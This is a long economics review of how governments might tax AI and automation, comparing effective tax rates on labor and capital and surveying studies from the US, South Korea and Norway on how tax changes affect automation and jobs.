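In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) is less worried about governments' ability to tax capital in this stage, provided people still control the AI. Most governments already tax dividends and profits, and he suggests that such taxes help the public accept the economic system as legitimate. He thinks economists need to rethink standard tax theory because it omits this benefit, which he expects to matter more than some lost investment in a world of abundance. If people don't control the AI, he asks why it would let them tax it. Korinek and Lockwood's model doesn't address this because it assumes that the government can always collect taxes.

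Weinzierl agrees that consumption taxes will probably have to rise in the first stage, but he sees this as a small step because most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and US tax breaks for retirement saving make the income tax resemble a consumption tax for most households. He is more concerned about people without work. He doubts that the universal payments favored by Korinek and Lockwood would be enough, and suggests large negative tax rates on earnings, which would add to workers' pay. This subsidy would lower the wage that firms have to offer, so they would automate less.

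### Owning a share of the profits

Some of these economists also propose that governments own shares in companies. Korinek and Lockwood favor sovereign wealth funds, or state-owned investment funds, because the funds would earn more if AI shifted income from wages to profits, just when labor taxes would raise less than expected. If AI proved less important, the returns would be modest, but the government would still have its old tax base. Buying shares at market prices also doesn't affect a firm's choice between a worker and a machine. And companies have little reason to hide profits from a shareholder, since they usually avoid taxes to have more to pay their shareholders.

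The risks depend on how the government pays for the shares and when it buys them. A fund that borrows to invest risks public money, and Dynan and colleagues point out that much of the gain from AI may go to early investors before ordinary buyers can invest. Their paper *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* recommends starting with modest purchases that a government could expand if income shifted toward capital.

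## Whether labor is taxed more heavily than capital

The case for a robot tax and many of the revenue projections above rest on the claim that governments tax labor more heavily than capital. Michel disputes this for the US, where he thinks the two face roughly similar taxes. Both sides have real figures to support them, but the figures cover different countries and assets and measure tax rates in different ways, and some of the most popular ones aren't tax rates.

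### Revenue shares and headline rates

People often support the claim that labor is taxed more heavily than capital with the share of government revenue that comes from work. For the US federal government, an article in the magazine IPS Journal puts that share at roughly 85%, Price and Suresh put it at 84% for 2024, and Wenger estimated about two-thirds. The two higher figures count all individual income tax as coming from work, although Americans also pay that tax on dividends, capital gains and the profits of businesses they own.

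Even an accurate figure for labor's share of tax revenue would not show whether labor is taxed at a higher rate than capital. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of income, owners of capital receive $40, and the government takes 20% from each. Labor supplies 60% of the revenue. If wages rise to $80 and capital income falls to $20, labor supplies 80%, but both tax rates are still 20%. The share does show how much revenue a government could lose if wages fell, which is why Price and Suresh use it.

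Headline tax rates don't establish whether labor or capital is taxed more heavily, or by how much. Axios compared the top US income tax rate of 37% with the 21% tax on corporate profit and the top rate of 23.8% on long-term capital gains. Most workers pay far less than 37% in income tax. Acemoglu and colleagues put the average income tax rate of people below the 95th percentile of earnings at about 10%, although these workers also bear payroll taxes, which the 37% rate excludes. The 21% and 23.8% taxes can both apply to the same profit, as Michel stresses, but deductions can reduce the corporate tax to zero.

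### US rates before the 2025 act

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated how much tax takes from the value of one more hour of work or one more dollar of investment. Their rate for labor is:

(h + p) × salary / compensation + (1 − v) × benefits / compensation

- h, the average income tax rate (about 10%)
- p, the payroll tax rate, counting the employer's and the worker's shares (15.3%)
- v, what a dollar of health insurance or pension contributions is worth to a worker (65 cents)
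- compensation, which is salary plus benefits

They based the tax rates on people below the 95th percentile because most jobs at risk of automation are in the middle of the income distribution. The result has stayed close to 25.5%. About 3 percentage points come from the second term, which is not really a tax because no government receives the 35 cents that workers lose on each dollar of benefits.

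Acemoglu and colleagues also give a higher rate of 33.5%, which accounts for the disability, unemployment or other benefits that people often give up when they take a job. They cite an estimate that a person out of work costs the public $4,900 a year, or about 8% of average compensation, and add that 8% to the 25.5%.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated separate capital tax rates for equipment, software and nonresidential buildings. They calculated these for several kinds of business, and for purchases with borrowed money and with owners' money, then averaged the results. For the corporate tax rate, they used the share of profit that corporations actually paid in tax (17.5% in 2018) instead of the legal rate of 21%. They added the taxes that shareholders and lenders pay, but many owners pay none. They assumed that stock was exempt from shareholder taxes unless US households held it directly.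 Households held 37% of corporate stock directly in 2018, down from 58% in 1981.

Tax rates on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s, and to about 5% after the 2017 tax law. Faster deductions account for about half of the decline. In 2002, Congress began letting firms deduct 30% of the cost of new equipment immediately. It later raised this to 50%, and it let firms deduct the full cost immediately from September 2010 through 2011 and again from 2018. Tax rates on buildings used to be lower than those on equipment but are now higher.

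Michel's main objection, like Zwick's, is that a corporate tax rate based on one year's payments looks too low when firms take deductions early. This is a reasonable criticism of the 10% figure, but it barely weakens the 5% figure, because the corporate tax rate cancels out of the user cost when a firm expenses a machine and pays for it with shareholders' money.

When a company borrows to buy a machine, a higher corporate rate lowers the estimated tax rate on the machine. If the machine is expensed, the formula Acemoglu and colleagues use gives roughly the lender's tax rate minus the corporate rate. Lenders pay an average of 16.8%, so the result is about −0.7% with a corporate rate of 17.5% and about −4.2% with the legal rate of 21%. The correction Michel wants would therefore slightly widen the tax gap between labor and machines.

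### US rates after the 2025 act

The Congressional Research Service uses the legal rate of 21% and accounts for the timing of deductions, and it still finds very low marginal effective tax rates on machines. These rates include the taxes that firms, their owners and their lenders pay.

The 2025 act restored full expensing, which lowered the rate on corporations' equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rate on prepackaged software fell from 20.2% to 1.8%, and the rate on factory buildings from 23.5% to 1.8%. Shops, offices and health care buildings did not qualify for expensing, and their rate stayed at about 22%. Research spending, which also earns a tax credit, has a rate of −47.2%, meaning that the tax system subsidizes it.

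The rate on all corporate assets except land and inventories fell from 12.5% to about 7%. For businesses that don't pay corporate tax, such as partnerships, it fell from 16.1% to 11.7%. Without the act, earlier tax breaks would have expired, and the first rate would have risen to 14.8% and the second to 24.4%, almost as high as the 25.5% that Acemoglu and colleagues estimate for labor.

The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* reports estimates of a similar fall for corporations, about 6 percentage points on average, and a larger fall for other businesses, about 8 points. The rate on corporations' factory buildings drops by about 20 points. That reduction may not last, because the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) describes expensing for certain buildings as temporary and expects it to lower the cost of capital only through 2028.

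The act also ended one tax advantage for investment in workers. Firms could already deduct spending on firm-specific skills immediately, so under the previous rules this spending faced a rate of 1.9%, compared with 20.2% for prepackaged software. Both rates are now 1.8%. This supports Michel's view that expensing gives machines the tax treatment that spending on workers already had, at least for spending on firm-specific skills.

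Congress also lowered taxes on work in the same act, and CBO expects people to work more as a result. But the act did this mostly by extending existing cuts that would otherwise have expired, so workers' taxes hardly changed in 2025. The gap between taxes on labor and taxes on equipment is therefore wider than it was just before the act, although both taxes are lower than they would have been without it.

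### Rates in other countries

The best recent figures on wage taxes come from the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich countries. Its *Overview* for 2025 gives the tax wedge on labor for a single, childless worker earning the average wage. The wedge includes income tax and social security contributions, minus any cash benefits.

The average wedge across OECD countries was 35.1%. Belgium had the highest, at 52.5%, followed by Germany at 49.3% and France at 47.2%. The UK's was 32.4%. It rose more than any other member country's that year, mainly because of higher employer contributions and frozen income tax thresholds. The US wedge was 30.0%, and New Zealand's was 20.8%. Colombia's was zero, but only because the OECD does not count compulsory pension and health contributions there as taxes.

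Countries also differ in how much of the wedge they collect from employers, which matters for automation where wages don't adjust. Employers' contributions make up 26.7% of the cost of employing a worker in France, 7.5% in the US, 0.7% in Denmark and 0% in New Zealand.

The OECD's wage figures have no equivalent for capital. Economists mostly use average rates to compare labor and capital taxes in countries other than the US. The average rates cited earlier are higher on labor in the European Union and in advanced economies as a group, and higher on capital in poorer countries.

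In *Capital Taxation, Development, and Globalization* (2024), Bachas, Fisher-Post and colleagues estimated effective tax rates on labor and capital in 154 countries. Rates on capital fell in developed countries between 1965 and 2018. They have risen in developing countries since 1990, partly because trade moved production into corporations and larger firms, where capital is taxed at higher rates.

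*Globalization and Factor Income Taxation*, the World Inequality Database's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that the worldwide tax rate on labor has risen by 10 percentage points since the 1960s, while the rate on capital has fallen by 5, and that the two have converged. Since labor's rate rose and capital's fell as they converged, capital must have been taxed more heavily than labor in the 1960s.

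The OECD's average tax wedge on labor has fallen slightly since 2000, so much of the rise in labor taxes in rich countries probably happened before then. Any widening of the gap between labor and capital taxes since 2000 more likely came from lower taxes on capital.

The table lists the main estimates. The two rows that pair OECD and Congressional Research Service figures compare an average rate on labor with a marginal rate on capital.

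| Country or group | Measure | Labor | Capital | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Acemoglu and colleagues, equipment and software | About 25% | About 20% | 2000 |
| US | Same | 25.5% | About 10% | 2010s |
| US | Same | 25.5% | About 5% | After the 2017 law |
| US | OECD tax wedge; Congressional Research Service, corporate equipment | 30.0% | 3.3% | 2025 |
| US | Same, corporate shops, offices and health care buildings | 30.0% | 22.1% | 2025 |
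| US | Averages cited by Michel | 17% (federal taxes only) | Mid-20s to mid-30s | Cited in 2026 |
| European Union | Average rates | 37.0% | 19.6% | Published in 2026 |
| Advanced economies | Average rates, Brollo and colleagues | Almost 10 points above capital | – | 2018 |
| OECD countries | OECD tax wedge | 35.1% | – | 2025 |
| About 150 countries | Change in average rates, World Inequality Database | Up 10 points | Down 5 points | Since the 1960s |

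### Average and marginal rates

Taken at face value, Michel's figures indicate that the US taxes capital more heavily than labor, the opposite of what most of the table shows. He cites a Treasury estimate that federal taxes take an average of 17% of labor income, and work by the economist Kyle Pomerleau that puts average effective tax rates on investment between the mid-20s and the mid-30s.

The difference arises mainly because an average rate on investment includes the tax on economic rents. In the earlier example of an expensed $100 machine, tax did not reduce the return when the machine brought in $110. When it brought in $130, the extra $4.20 of tax was 14% of the $30 profit. The more profitable the investment, the closer the average rate gets to 21%, while the marginal rate remains zero.

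The paper by Acemoglu and colleagues gives both average and marginal tax rates. In 2011, corporations paid an average of 26.4% of their profit in tax, and shareholders paid 11.8% of what was left. The combined rate was about 35%, compared with 25.5% on labor, even though the marginal rate on equipment was only about 10% in those years. By 2018, the average corporate rate had fallen to 17.5%. If shareholders still paid 11.8%, the combined rate was about 27%, almost the same as the rate on labor. Michel's conclusion that labor and capital bear similar taxes is therefore reasonable for the profits of US corporations as a whole.

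But the relevant rate for a firm deciding whether to automate one more task is the marginal rate, because the machine for that task would earn little more than it costs. Average rates are more useful for predicting how revenue changes when income moves from wages to profits.

Comparing a marginal effective tax rate on capital with a tax wedge on labor can also overstate how heavily capital is taxed. The wedge is tax as a share of the worker's total cost, while the marginal rate is tax as a share of the machine's return after wear. For the $225,000 machine with somewhat slow deductions, the marginal rate was 10.3%, but tax was only 3.8% of the machine's yearly cost, because most of that cost was wear. If a government set the wedge and the marginal rate equal, tax would still make up a larger share of the worker's cost than of the machine's.

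### Owners' taxes and borrowed money

The tax rate on a machine also depends on whether it includes the taxes its owners pay. For software that a corporation buys with shareholders' money and expenses, the Congressional Research Service puts the rate at zero for the firm alone and 7.8% with shareholders' taxes on dividends and capital gains. It is that low because so many shareholders owe little or no US tax. If they all paid the top rate of 23.8% each year, the combined rate would be about 24%, and the gap with labor would nearly disappear.

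Debt has an even larger effect. For software bought entirely with borrowed money, the Congressional Research Service estimates a tax rate of −23.3%. At that rate, software that earns about 4.1% before tax gives savers 5% after tax, with the tax system making up the difference. Corporations finance about a third of their investment with debt, which lowers the overall rate on software to 1.8%.

Inflation is part of the reason the tax rate on debt-financed investment is so low. If a lender charges 7% when prices are rising by 2%, the loan costs the firm about 5% after inflation, but the firm deducts the full 7%. Acemoglu and colleagues use inflation-adjusted interest rates, which leave out this extra deduction. That helps explain why their tax rates for debt are much closer to zero.

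Whether a building is taxed more heavily than labor can depend on how the firm pays for it. For shops, offices and health care buildings, the tax rate is 2.8% with borrowed money and 26.8% with shareholders' money. The 26.8% rate is higher than the 25.5% that Acemoglu and colleagues estimate for labor.

### Contributions that earn benefits

The OECD, like Acemoglu and colleagues, counts social security contributions in full, although workers receive benefits in return for many of them. The employer's and worker's contributions to US Social Security together come to 12.4% of the wage, or about 11.5% of the total cost of employing an average worker. If workers valued their future pensions as much as the contributions, the US wedge would be about 18.5% instead of 30.0%. That is still far above the 3.3% rate on equipment but below the 22.1% rate on shops and offices.

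Whether contributions count as taxes matters more in countries that rely heavily on them. Income tax takes 14.2% of the cost of an average worker in Germany and 12.2% in France, less than the 15.4% it takes in the US. Contributions make up the rest of the German and French tax wedges. In Denmark, income tax accounts for nearly all of the 35.8% wedge. If contributions are treated as the price of insurance instead of as taxes, Denmark taxes work more than twice as heavily as Germany. The OECD's totals, which include contributions, put Germany well above Denmark.

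Some social contributions should count as a tax on labor, because in many countries a worker who earns more pays more for public health insurance without getting better care. The right figure for the tax on labor in Germany or France lies somewhere between the income tax rate and the full tax wedge, depending on how closely each benefit follows a worker's own contributions.

### Where the claim holds and where it fails

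The claim that labor is taxed more heavily than capital is strongest for the equipment and software that US firms use to automate. The gap between the two tax rates was small in 2000, when these assets were taxed at about 20%, but it has been wide since the 2010s. It disappears today only if one assumes both that workers value Social Security contributions like cash and that nearly all shareholders pay the top tax rate on their returns. The first assumption is plausible for some workers, but the second contradicts the evidence on who owns US stock.

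The claim is weaker for other US assets. Labor is taxed at a somewhat higher rate than shops and offices when firms use a normal mix of debt and equity, but not when they use only equity. The tax rates on labor and on corporate profits as a whole, including economic rents, are close enough that small changes in method can change which is higher.

On average, labor is taxed more heavily than capital in the European Union and in advanced economies as a group, though part of the gap comes from contributions that buy pensions and insurance. These averages don't show how individual European countries tax a new machine compared with a new worker. In developing countries, labor is generally not taxed more heavily than capital, and taxes on capital have risen since 1990, moving these countries further from the pattern that Gates and other supporters of a robot tax describe.

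## Whether tax breaks for equipment reduce employment

The gap between US taxes on labor and on equipment reduces employment only if firms respond by replacing workers. But a tax break for equipment also makes production cheaper, so a firm may sell more and hire more people even if it needs fewer for each unit of output. Studies of actual tax changes have found both responses.

### Substitution and output

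Economists call the switch from workers to machines the substitution effect, and the change in hiring that comes from selling more or less the output effect. If a firm pays a fixed wage and passes its savings on to its customers, a standard formula gives the percentage rise in employment when machines become 1% cheaper to use:

s × (η − σ)

- s, the share of the firm's costs that goes to machines
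- η, the percentage by which its sales rise when it cuts its prices by 1%
- σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and labor, or how readily the firm swaps one for the other

In the table, machines account for 30% of costs and their yearly cost falls by 2.5%, the Congressional Research Service's estimate for equipment under the 2025 act. The σ of 1.7 for software is the estimate Brollo and colleagues cite. The other values are invented.

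| Machine | Who gets the tax break | σ | η | Substitution effect | Output effect | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press that needs an operator | One firm | 0.5 | 2 | −0.4% | +1.5% | +1.1% |
| Press that needs an operator | Every firm in the industry | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4% | +0.6% | +0.2% |
| Software that does a clerk's work | Every firm in the industry | 1.7 | 0.8 | −1.3% | +0.6% | −0.7% |

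A firm that alone gets a tax break can win many customers from its competitors by cutting prices. If its competitors get the same break, they can all expand only as far as the market grows. Most studies of tax changes compare firms or places that gained a lot with others that gained little, so some of the extra jobs they find may have come from competitors.

### Bonus depreciation and US jobs

Bonus depreciation, which Congress introduced in 2002, helps industries with longer-lived equipment more. At the 35% corporate tax rate that applied until 2018, expensing lowered the price of equipment by about 5% for an industry whose ordinary deductions were worth 86 cents per dollar of equipment, but by less than 2% for an industry with shorter-lived equipment, whose deductions were already worth 95 cents.

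*Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2020) compares US counties using these differences and data on where each industry operates. Counties where investment costs fell further gained jobs, at a cost of $53,000 per job, but average earnings did not rise. Employment rose once and then leveled off, while capital kept growing. Garrett and colleagues infer that σ increases over time and can exceed 1. When σ exceeds 1, cheaper machines raise the share of income that goes to capital, so a county can gain jobs while its labor share falls.

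These are partial-equilibrium estimates, which leave out effects on the rest of the economy. Suppose a county gains 100 jobs from the tax break, and 50 of them move from a county that the tax break does not help. Employment in the first county rises by 150 jobs relative to the second, but the country gains only 50.

*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) used confidential US Census Bureau data to compare how manufacturing plants changed when tax policies lowered the cost of capital. Both investment and employment rose, and demand grew most for production workers, who work directly with the machinery. Plants also produced more, but wages and productivity did not improve.

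This result is what a strong output effect would produce, and it is the best evidence against the view that tax breaks for equipment destroy factory jobs. It also fits Brollo and colleagues' treatment of machinery as generally complementary to labor. But bonus depreciation covers nearly all factory equipment, most of which needs people to run it, so a tax break limited to robots could have a different effect.

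### Fewer routine jobs, more skilled ones

Large changes in who has a job may not show up in total employment. In *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, Tuzel and Zhang (2021) studied Section 179 of the US tax code, which lets small businesses deduct the cost of equipment immediately. States choose whether to allow the same deduction on state taxes. Tuzel and Zhang compared eligible firms with larger, ineligible ones as states expanded the deduction, using data on each workplace's occupations and computer investment.

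Eligible firms bought more equipment and hired more skilled workers right away. They also cut routine jobs, but with a delay of up to two years. The hiring and the cuts roughly offset each other, and the effect on total employment was not statistically significant.

A hypothetical firm with 600 routine and 400 skilled workers illustrates how this can happen. A tax break leads it to buy software that does some of the routine work but requires more skilled staff. The firm would now need 540 routine and 420 skilled workers to produce the same amount. But its costs have fallen, so it cuts its prices and sells 5% more, which raises those numbers to 567 and 441. It ends up with 33 fewer routine workers and 41 more skilled ones, a net gain of eight. If sales had risen by 12%, routine employment would have grown too.

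The production workers in the plants Curtis and colleagues studied may have been in that position. The type of equipment probably matters too, since a new press needs an operator, while accounting software can replace a bookkeeper.

A count of jobs also doesn't show whether the 33 routine workers can do any of the 41 skilled jobs. If they can't, they bear the kind of loss that Beraja and Zorzi use to justify a temporary tax on automation, even though the firm is growing. Because of the delay, a study that followed these firms for only a year would have found the new skilled jobs but missed most of the lost routine ones.

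### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea provides a test of the opposite policy because it made automation more expensive. For years, it had given firms a tax credit for automation equipment, such as robots and automatic warehouse systems, on top of ordinary depreciation. In August 2017, the government announced a cut to the credit. Yoon (2017) reported in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* that the change might slow automation.

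In 2018, the credit fell from 5% to 3% of the purchase price for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones. Small firms kept their 7% credit. An affected firm paid $2,000 more tax when it bought a $100,000 robot. For the $225,000 machine in the earlier example, losing two percentage points of credit would add about $1,300 to the yearly cost.

Braun (2026) studied the results with four co-authors in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*. Using data from 2014 to 2021, they estimate that after the cut, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year, relative to the same industries in Japan. They also matched affected Korean firms with similar unaffected ones and found that investment at the affected firms fell by about 3% of total assets.

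The drop in robots is large for such a small tax change, though other research has found strong responses too. Braun calculates that two percentage points of credit are worth slightly more to a firm than 40% bonus depreciation on a machine it would otherwise deduct over ten years. She cites research by Eichfelder and colleagues in which investment fell by 17 to 20% after a government abolished a 40% bonus. But robot installations in South Korea began to fall in 2017, before the cut took effect, even though firms had a reason to buy early and claim the larger credit, so something else was probably reducing demand as well.

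The evidence on jobs is weaker. Employment at affected firms rose by an estimated 2%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, states in its summary that affected firms increased employment. In Braun's results, this holds only for larger and older firms, which usually find it easier to raise money. Employment at these firms rose by about 4%, but their total staff costs did not rise significantly, so the new workers were probably low-paid.

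However, these firms did not reduce their total investment. Smaller and younger firms cut theirs by an amount equal to about 5% of their assets, and they did not hire significantly more people. Braun and her co-authors think the larger firms switched from robots to workers and other equipment, but they could not check this because they had no data on which firms bought robots.

Kang, Lee and Quach studied the same reform. According to Braun, they also found that firms adopted fewer robots, and that employment rose by about 3.8% at firms with revenues of 50 to 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million), while earnings per worker fell. Two studies using different methods have therefore found a gain of about 4% for some firms. But Kang and colleagues found that less than a quarter of large firms used the credit. If only those firms hired more people, they would have to expand their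 workforces by at least 16% to produce an average gain of 4%, which is hard to believe for a tax change worth 2% of a machine's price.

Other policies may account for part of the gain. The same government reduced research credits for large firms and a credit for safety equipment. South Korea also raised its minimum wage by almost 30% over 2018 and 2019. If the increase led small firms to hire fewer people, employment at medium-sized and large firms would look better by comparison, regardless of any change in robot use.

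### A payroll tax increase in Norway

A payroll tax also widens the gap between tax rates on labor and machines, but by raising the tax on labor. It makes production more expensive, so the output effect reduces employment too. Two governments could therefore create the same gap with opposite results for jobs, one by cutting taxes on machines and the other by raising taxes on wages.

*Taxing Labor* (Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner, 2026) studies an increase of this kind in Norway, where employers pay a payroll tax of 0 to 14.1% depending on where each worker lives. A European court ruled against these regional differences, and in 2004 Norway began raising most of the lower rates toward 14.1%. In 2006, European regulators unexpectedly allowed the differences again, and Norway restored the old rates in 2007.

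Ku and colleagues compared 2,016 firms that expected their average rate to rise by at least three percentage points with 9,852 firms that expected a smaller increase or none. The average difference between the groups was 5.8 percentage points. The researchers excluded small firms, which a subsidy largely protected.

Wages did not fall to offset the tax, so employers bore it. Norwegian workers' benefits do not depend on their employer's tax rate, so this result fits the evidence that workers bear payroll taxes mainly when they get something in return. Employment fell by about 6%, mostly because firms hired fewer people and opened fewer new plants. Existing employees were no more likely to lose their jobs.

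The tax also raised the share of firms that imported automation equipment, such as robots and numerically controlled machine tools, by about 2 percentage points from 23%. Spending on research and development rose by about 21%, and there was weaker evidence that firms produced more innovations that reduced labor costs. Sales hardly changed. Output per worker rose by about 6%, but total factor productivity, which also accounts for the use of capital, rose by only 0.4%. The tax therefore led firms to produce about the same amount with fewer people without making them much more efficient overall, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation.

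Employment did not recover after the tax cut of 2007, at least through 2010. If firms had only changed their mix of workers and machines within the same production process, they should have resumed hiring. Ku and colleagues conclude that firms had reorganized production and handed whole tasks to machines. They also note that the labor share fell by about 5%, whereas a model without automation predicts a rise when σ is below 1. But this evidence is not independent of the first, because once the tax was back at its old rate and output per worker was still higher, the labor share had to be lower unless wages caught up.

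Automation can't explain all of the lost jobs, because medium-sized firms also cut employment and showed little sign of adopting new technology. Only the larger firms imported more automation equipment and spent more on research. The payroll tax increase applied to some firms but not their competitors, so it may have reduced their sales more, and wages less, than a nationwide increase would have.

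### From factory equipment to AI

All of these tax changes came before firms widely used generative AI, and much of the evidence comes from manufacturing. AI may affect different workers. *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies* (Aum and Shin, 2025) compared Korean regions with different exposure to digital technologies, including AI. Highly skilled workers and women lost the most, especially in services outside information technology, whereas robots had mainly hurt less skilled men in manufacturing. Tuzel and Zhang's split between routine and skilled jobs may therefore be a poor guide to which jobs a tax break for AI would put at risk.

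The substitution effect could be stronger for AI than for factory equipment, because a system that handles a whole task needs no operator. The output effect could be weaker. For example, a law firm that replaces its clerks with software may not save enough to cut its fees and attract many more clients. But firms can also use new technology to make new types of products. Braun cites a study by Hirvonen and colleagues in which firms that received a Finnish technology subsidy did this and did not replace workers.

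Tax breaks also have little effect on the yearly cost of software, which the 2025 act lowered by only 1.7% for prepackaged programs. If software makes up 5% of a firm's costs, σ is 1.7 and η is 0.8, the formula gives a fall in employment of less than 0.1%. The risk of job losses lies in tasks where a worker and a machine cost nearly the same, and the Norwegian results suggest that firms may not rehire even if the government later removes the tax advantage.

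Direct evidence on AI and jobs is mixed. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, Park and Shin (2025) found that Korean firms employed more people after adopting either robots or AI, although the immediate gain was in temporary jobs. Only AI raised output per worker, and labor's share of income fell. Firms that are already growing may be more likely to adopt AI, which would make its effect on employment look better than it is.

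The OECD's *The impact of AI on the labour market* covers South Korea from 2018 to 2023. Older forms of AI were associated with slower growth in permanent full-time jobs, particularly in manufacturing, but generative AI was not. In a survey of Korean firms, 95.5% reported no change in the size or makeup of teams that had adopted AI. The data do not cover the far more capable AI systems that firms use now.

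Georgieva cited a more recent and more worrying figure in October 2026, a 10% fall in demand for highly exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific. Demand for workers who can use AI has grown, which resembles Tuzel and Zhang's finding that skilled hiring grew while routine jobs disappeared.

The figure does not isolate the effect of taxes, so it would be a mistake to blame them for the fall. Firms would have adopted AI under any tax system, and demand for these workers also depends on the wider economy. Tax rules also differ within the region. In Brollo and colleagues' data, Hong Kong, New Zealand and Singapore were among the exceptions that favored software. If taxes were an important cause, demand for exposed workers should have fallen most where the tax system favors software, but a single figure for the whole region can't show whether it did.

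## What a neutral tax treatment of automation would require

People on both sides of the debate over taxing AI say they want neutral taxes. Leddy, in *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*, found neutrality to be a common theme among experts across the policy spectrum. But a tax can only be neutral toward a particular choice, and they have three different choices in mind:

- **Between a worker and a machine.** Taxes do not change which of the two is cheaper. Georgieva's advice concerns this choice.
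- **Among kinds of investment.** Every asset faces the same marginal effective tax rate. This is what Brollo and colleagues mean by a neutral tax system.
- **Between spending now and saving.** Taxes leave the ordinary return on savings alone. Michel's defense of expensing relies partly on this meaning.

### The same machine under each meaning

Without taxes, the yearly cost is $50,000 for the worker in the earlier example and $51,750 for the $225,000 machine. The table applies different tax rules to these costs. It assumes that the employer bears the 7.65% payroll tax, the profit tax is 21%, and the firm uses money from shareholders who owe no tax on their returns.

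| Rules | Worker | Machine | Firm's choice | Worker or machine | Among investments | Spending or saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax; expensing for every asset | $53,825 | $51,750 | Machine | Not neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Payroll tax; deductions in step with wear for every asset | $53,825 | $56,535 | Worker | Slightly favors worker | Neutral | Not neutral |
| Payroll tax; slower deductions for this machine, expensing for other assets | $53,825 | $55,709 | Worker | Neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral |
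| No employer payroll tax; expensing for every asset | $50,000 | $51,750 | Worker | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

The first two sets of rules both treat all investments alike, yet they lead the firm to opposite choices. So treating all investments alike doesn't determine whether taxes favor automation.

In the third row, the government raises the machine's cost by 7.65% to match the payroll tax. It makes the firm spread its deductions over a little more than ten years, so that they are worth 71 cents per dollar spent. The machine's marginal effective tax rate is then 18%. Taxes have little effect on the yearly cost of software, so raising that cost by 7.65% would require a rate of about 31% on software that loses 38% of its value a year. A building that loses 3% a year would require a rate of only 9.5%. A government that matched the payroll tax this way for every asset would no longer be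 neutral among investments.

The last row is neutral in all three senses, but the government has to make up another $3,825 per worker. If wages have already fallen enough to absorb the payroll tax, the worker costs $50,000 in the first row too, and expensing alone makes the system neutral in all three senses. Much of the disagreement between Michel and his critics therefore depends on who bears the payroll tax.

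### Lower payroll taxes

If firms can expense machines, the firm in the example keeps the worker once the employer's payroll tax falls below 3.5%. Cutting the tax from 7.65% to 3.5% costs the government $2,075 a year for each worker earning $50,000, including workers whom no machine could replace. If the cut saves one job in 20, each saved job costs $41,500 a year, and if it saves only one in 100, each costs $207,500.

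Payroll taxes fund Social Security and Medicare, so cutting them hurts retirees unless other taxpayers replace the lost revenue. A cut also does little to slow automation where workers bear the tax, because most of the money goes into higher pay. A cut limited to workers near the minimum wage, whose pay can't fall to offset the tax, would be better targeted. But employers would face a higher tax bill when they raised someone's pay above the limit.

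Norwegian firms did not rehire after their payroll tax came back down, so a payroll tax cut may do more to prevent automation than to reverse it.

### Slower depreciation

In a close case, a small change in the deduction schedule can decide whether the firm automates. If the firm has to deduct the machine's price in equal parts over five years, the machine costs about $53,640 a year, and the firm still buys it. If the deductions are spread over six years, the machine costs about $54,060 a year, and the firm keeps the worker.

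Slower depreciation corrects a tax advantage for machines where employers bear the payroll tax, but it also raises the cost of equipment that workers use. Curtis and colleagues found that factories hired more production workers when tax policies made equipment cheaper, so the reform could eliminate some of those jobs. Firms with little cash might also invest less, as smaller and younger firms did after South Korea cut its automation credit.

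Slower depreciation brings in money early, but much of it is tax that firms would otherwise have paid later. Unless the government slows deductions for all assets, it will favor some investments over others.

### Expensing without interest deductions

When the firm borrowed about a third of the machine's price, the interest deduction lowered the machine's yearly cost from $51,750 to about $50,710. Removing the deduction returns the cost to $51,750, the same as it would be without taxes, and treats borrowed money and shareholders' money alike.

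The government still taxes economic rents. If the machine does work worth $60,000 in its first year, which is $8,250 more than its cost, the tax on that rent is about $1,730. Gordon and Patel note that a tax on a true windfall does not reduce the investment that produced it.

Firms that depend on loans would lose most, especially small ones that can't easily sell shares. A government could exempt existing loans, though it would then collect less at first. The reform would make taxes neutral among investments, but the worker in the example would still cost $2,075 more than the machine if the employer bears the payroll tax.

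### Training and equipment

When a firm can deduct software but not retraining, as in the earlier $10,000 example, retraining has to be worth about 27% more than the software to be the better choice. Allowing the same deduction for both removes this bias.

Raising the limit on the deduction would reduce tax revenue, including revenue from firms that disguise pay as training. Muresianu would pair the higher limit with repealing education tax credits he considers ineffective, so people who use those credits would lose out.

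Even with a full deduction, learning would be taxed, because payroll and income taxes take part of the higher wage that a worker earns with new skills. Acemoglu and colleagues added this effect to their model of US taxes and found that it strengthened the case for taxing labor less.

### Simulated reforms

Acemoglu and colleagues used their model to ask what taxes would make people best off while raising the same revenue. They did not aim for equal tax rates. In their formulas, T is the tax rate divided by one minus the tax rate:

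Capital: T = m / k

Labor: T = m / e − (1 − m) × f

- m, which rises with the government's need for revenue (about 0.24 in the main case)
- k, how strongly the supply of capital responds to its after-tax return (0.65)
- e, how strongly the supply of labor responds to after-tax pay (0.7)
- f, the gap between the wage and what it costs people to work, caused by problems in the labor market (0.15)

The first term in each formula means that a government should tax something less if a tax would greatly reduce its supply. The second term in the labor formula lowers the tax because too few people have jobs even without taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues based f on studies that found lasting earnings losses of 5 to 25% among people who lost their jobs.

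The formulas give a tax rate of 26.65% on capital and 18.22% on labor, compared with 10% and 25.5% in the US in the 2010s. The table shows the effects of moving to the formulas' rates, and of smaller reforms that include an automation tax. With an automation tax of 10.15%, firms automate a task only if that cuts its cost by more than 10.15%. The firm in the earlier example would save only about 4%, so it would keep its worker.

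| Reform | Employment | Labor share | Net output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best taxes on capital and labor, no automation tax | +4.02% | +0.78 points | +0.44% |
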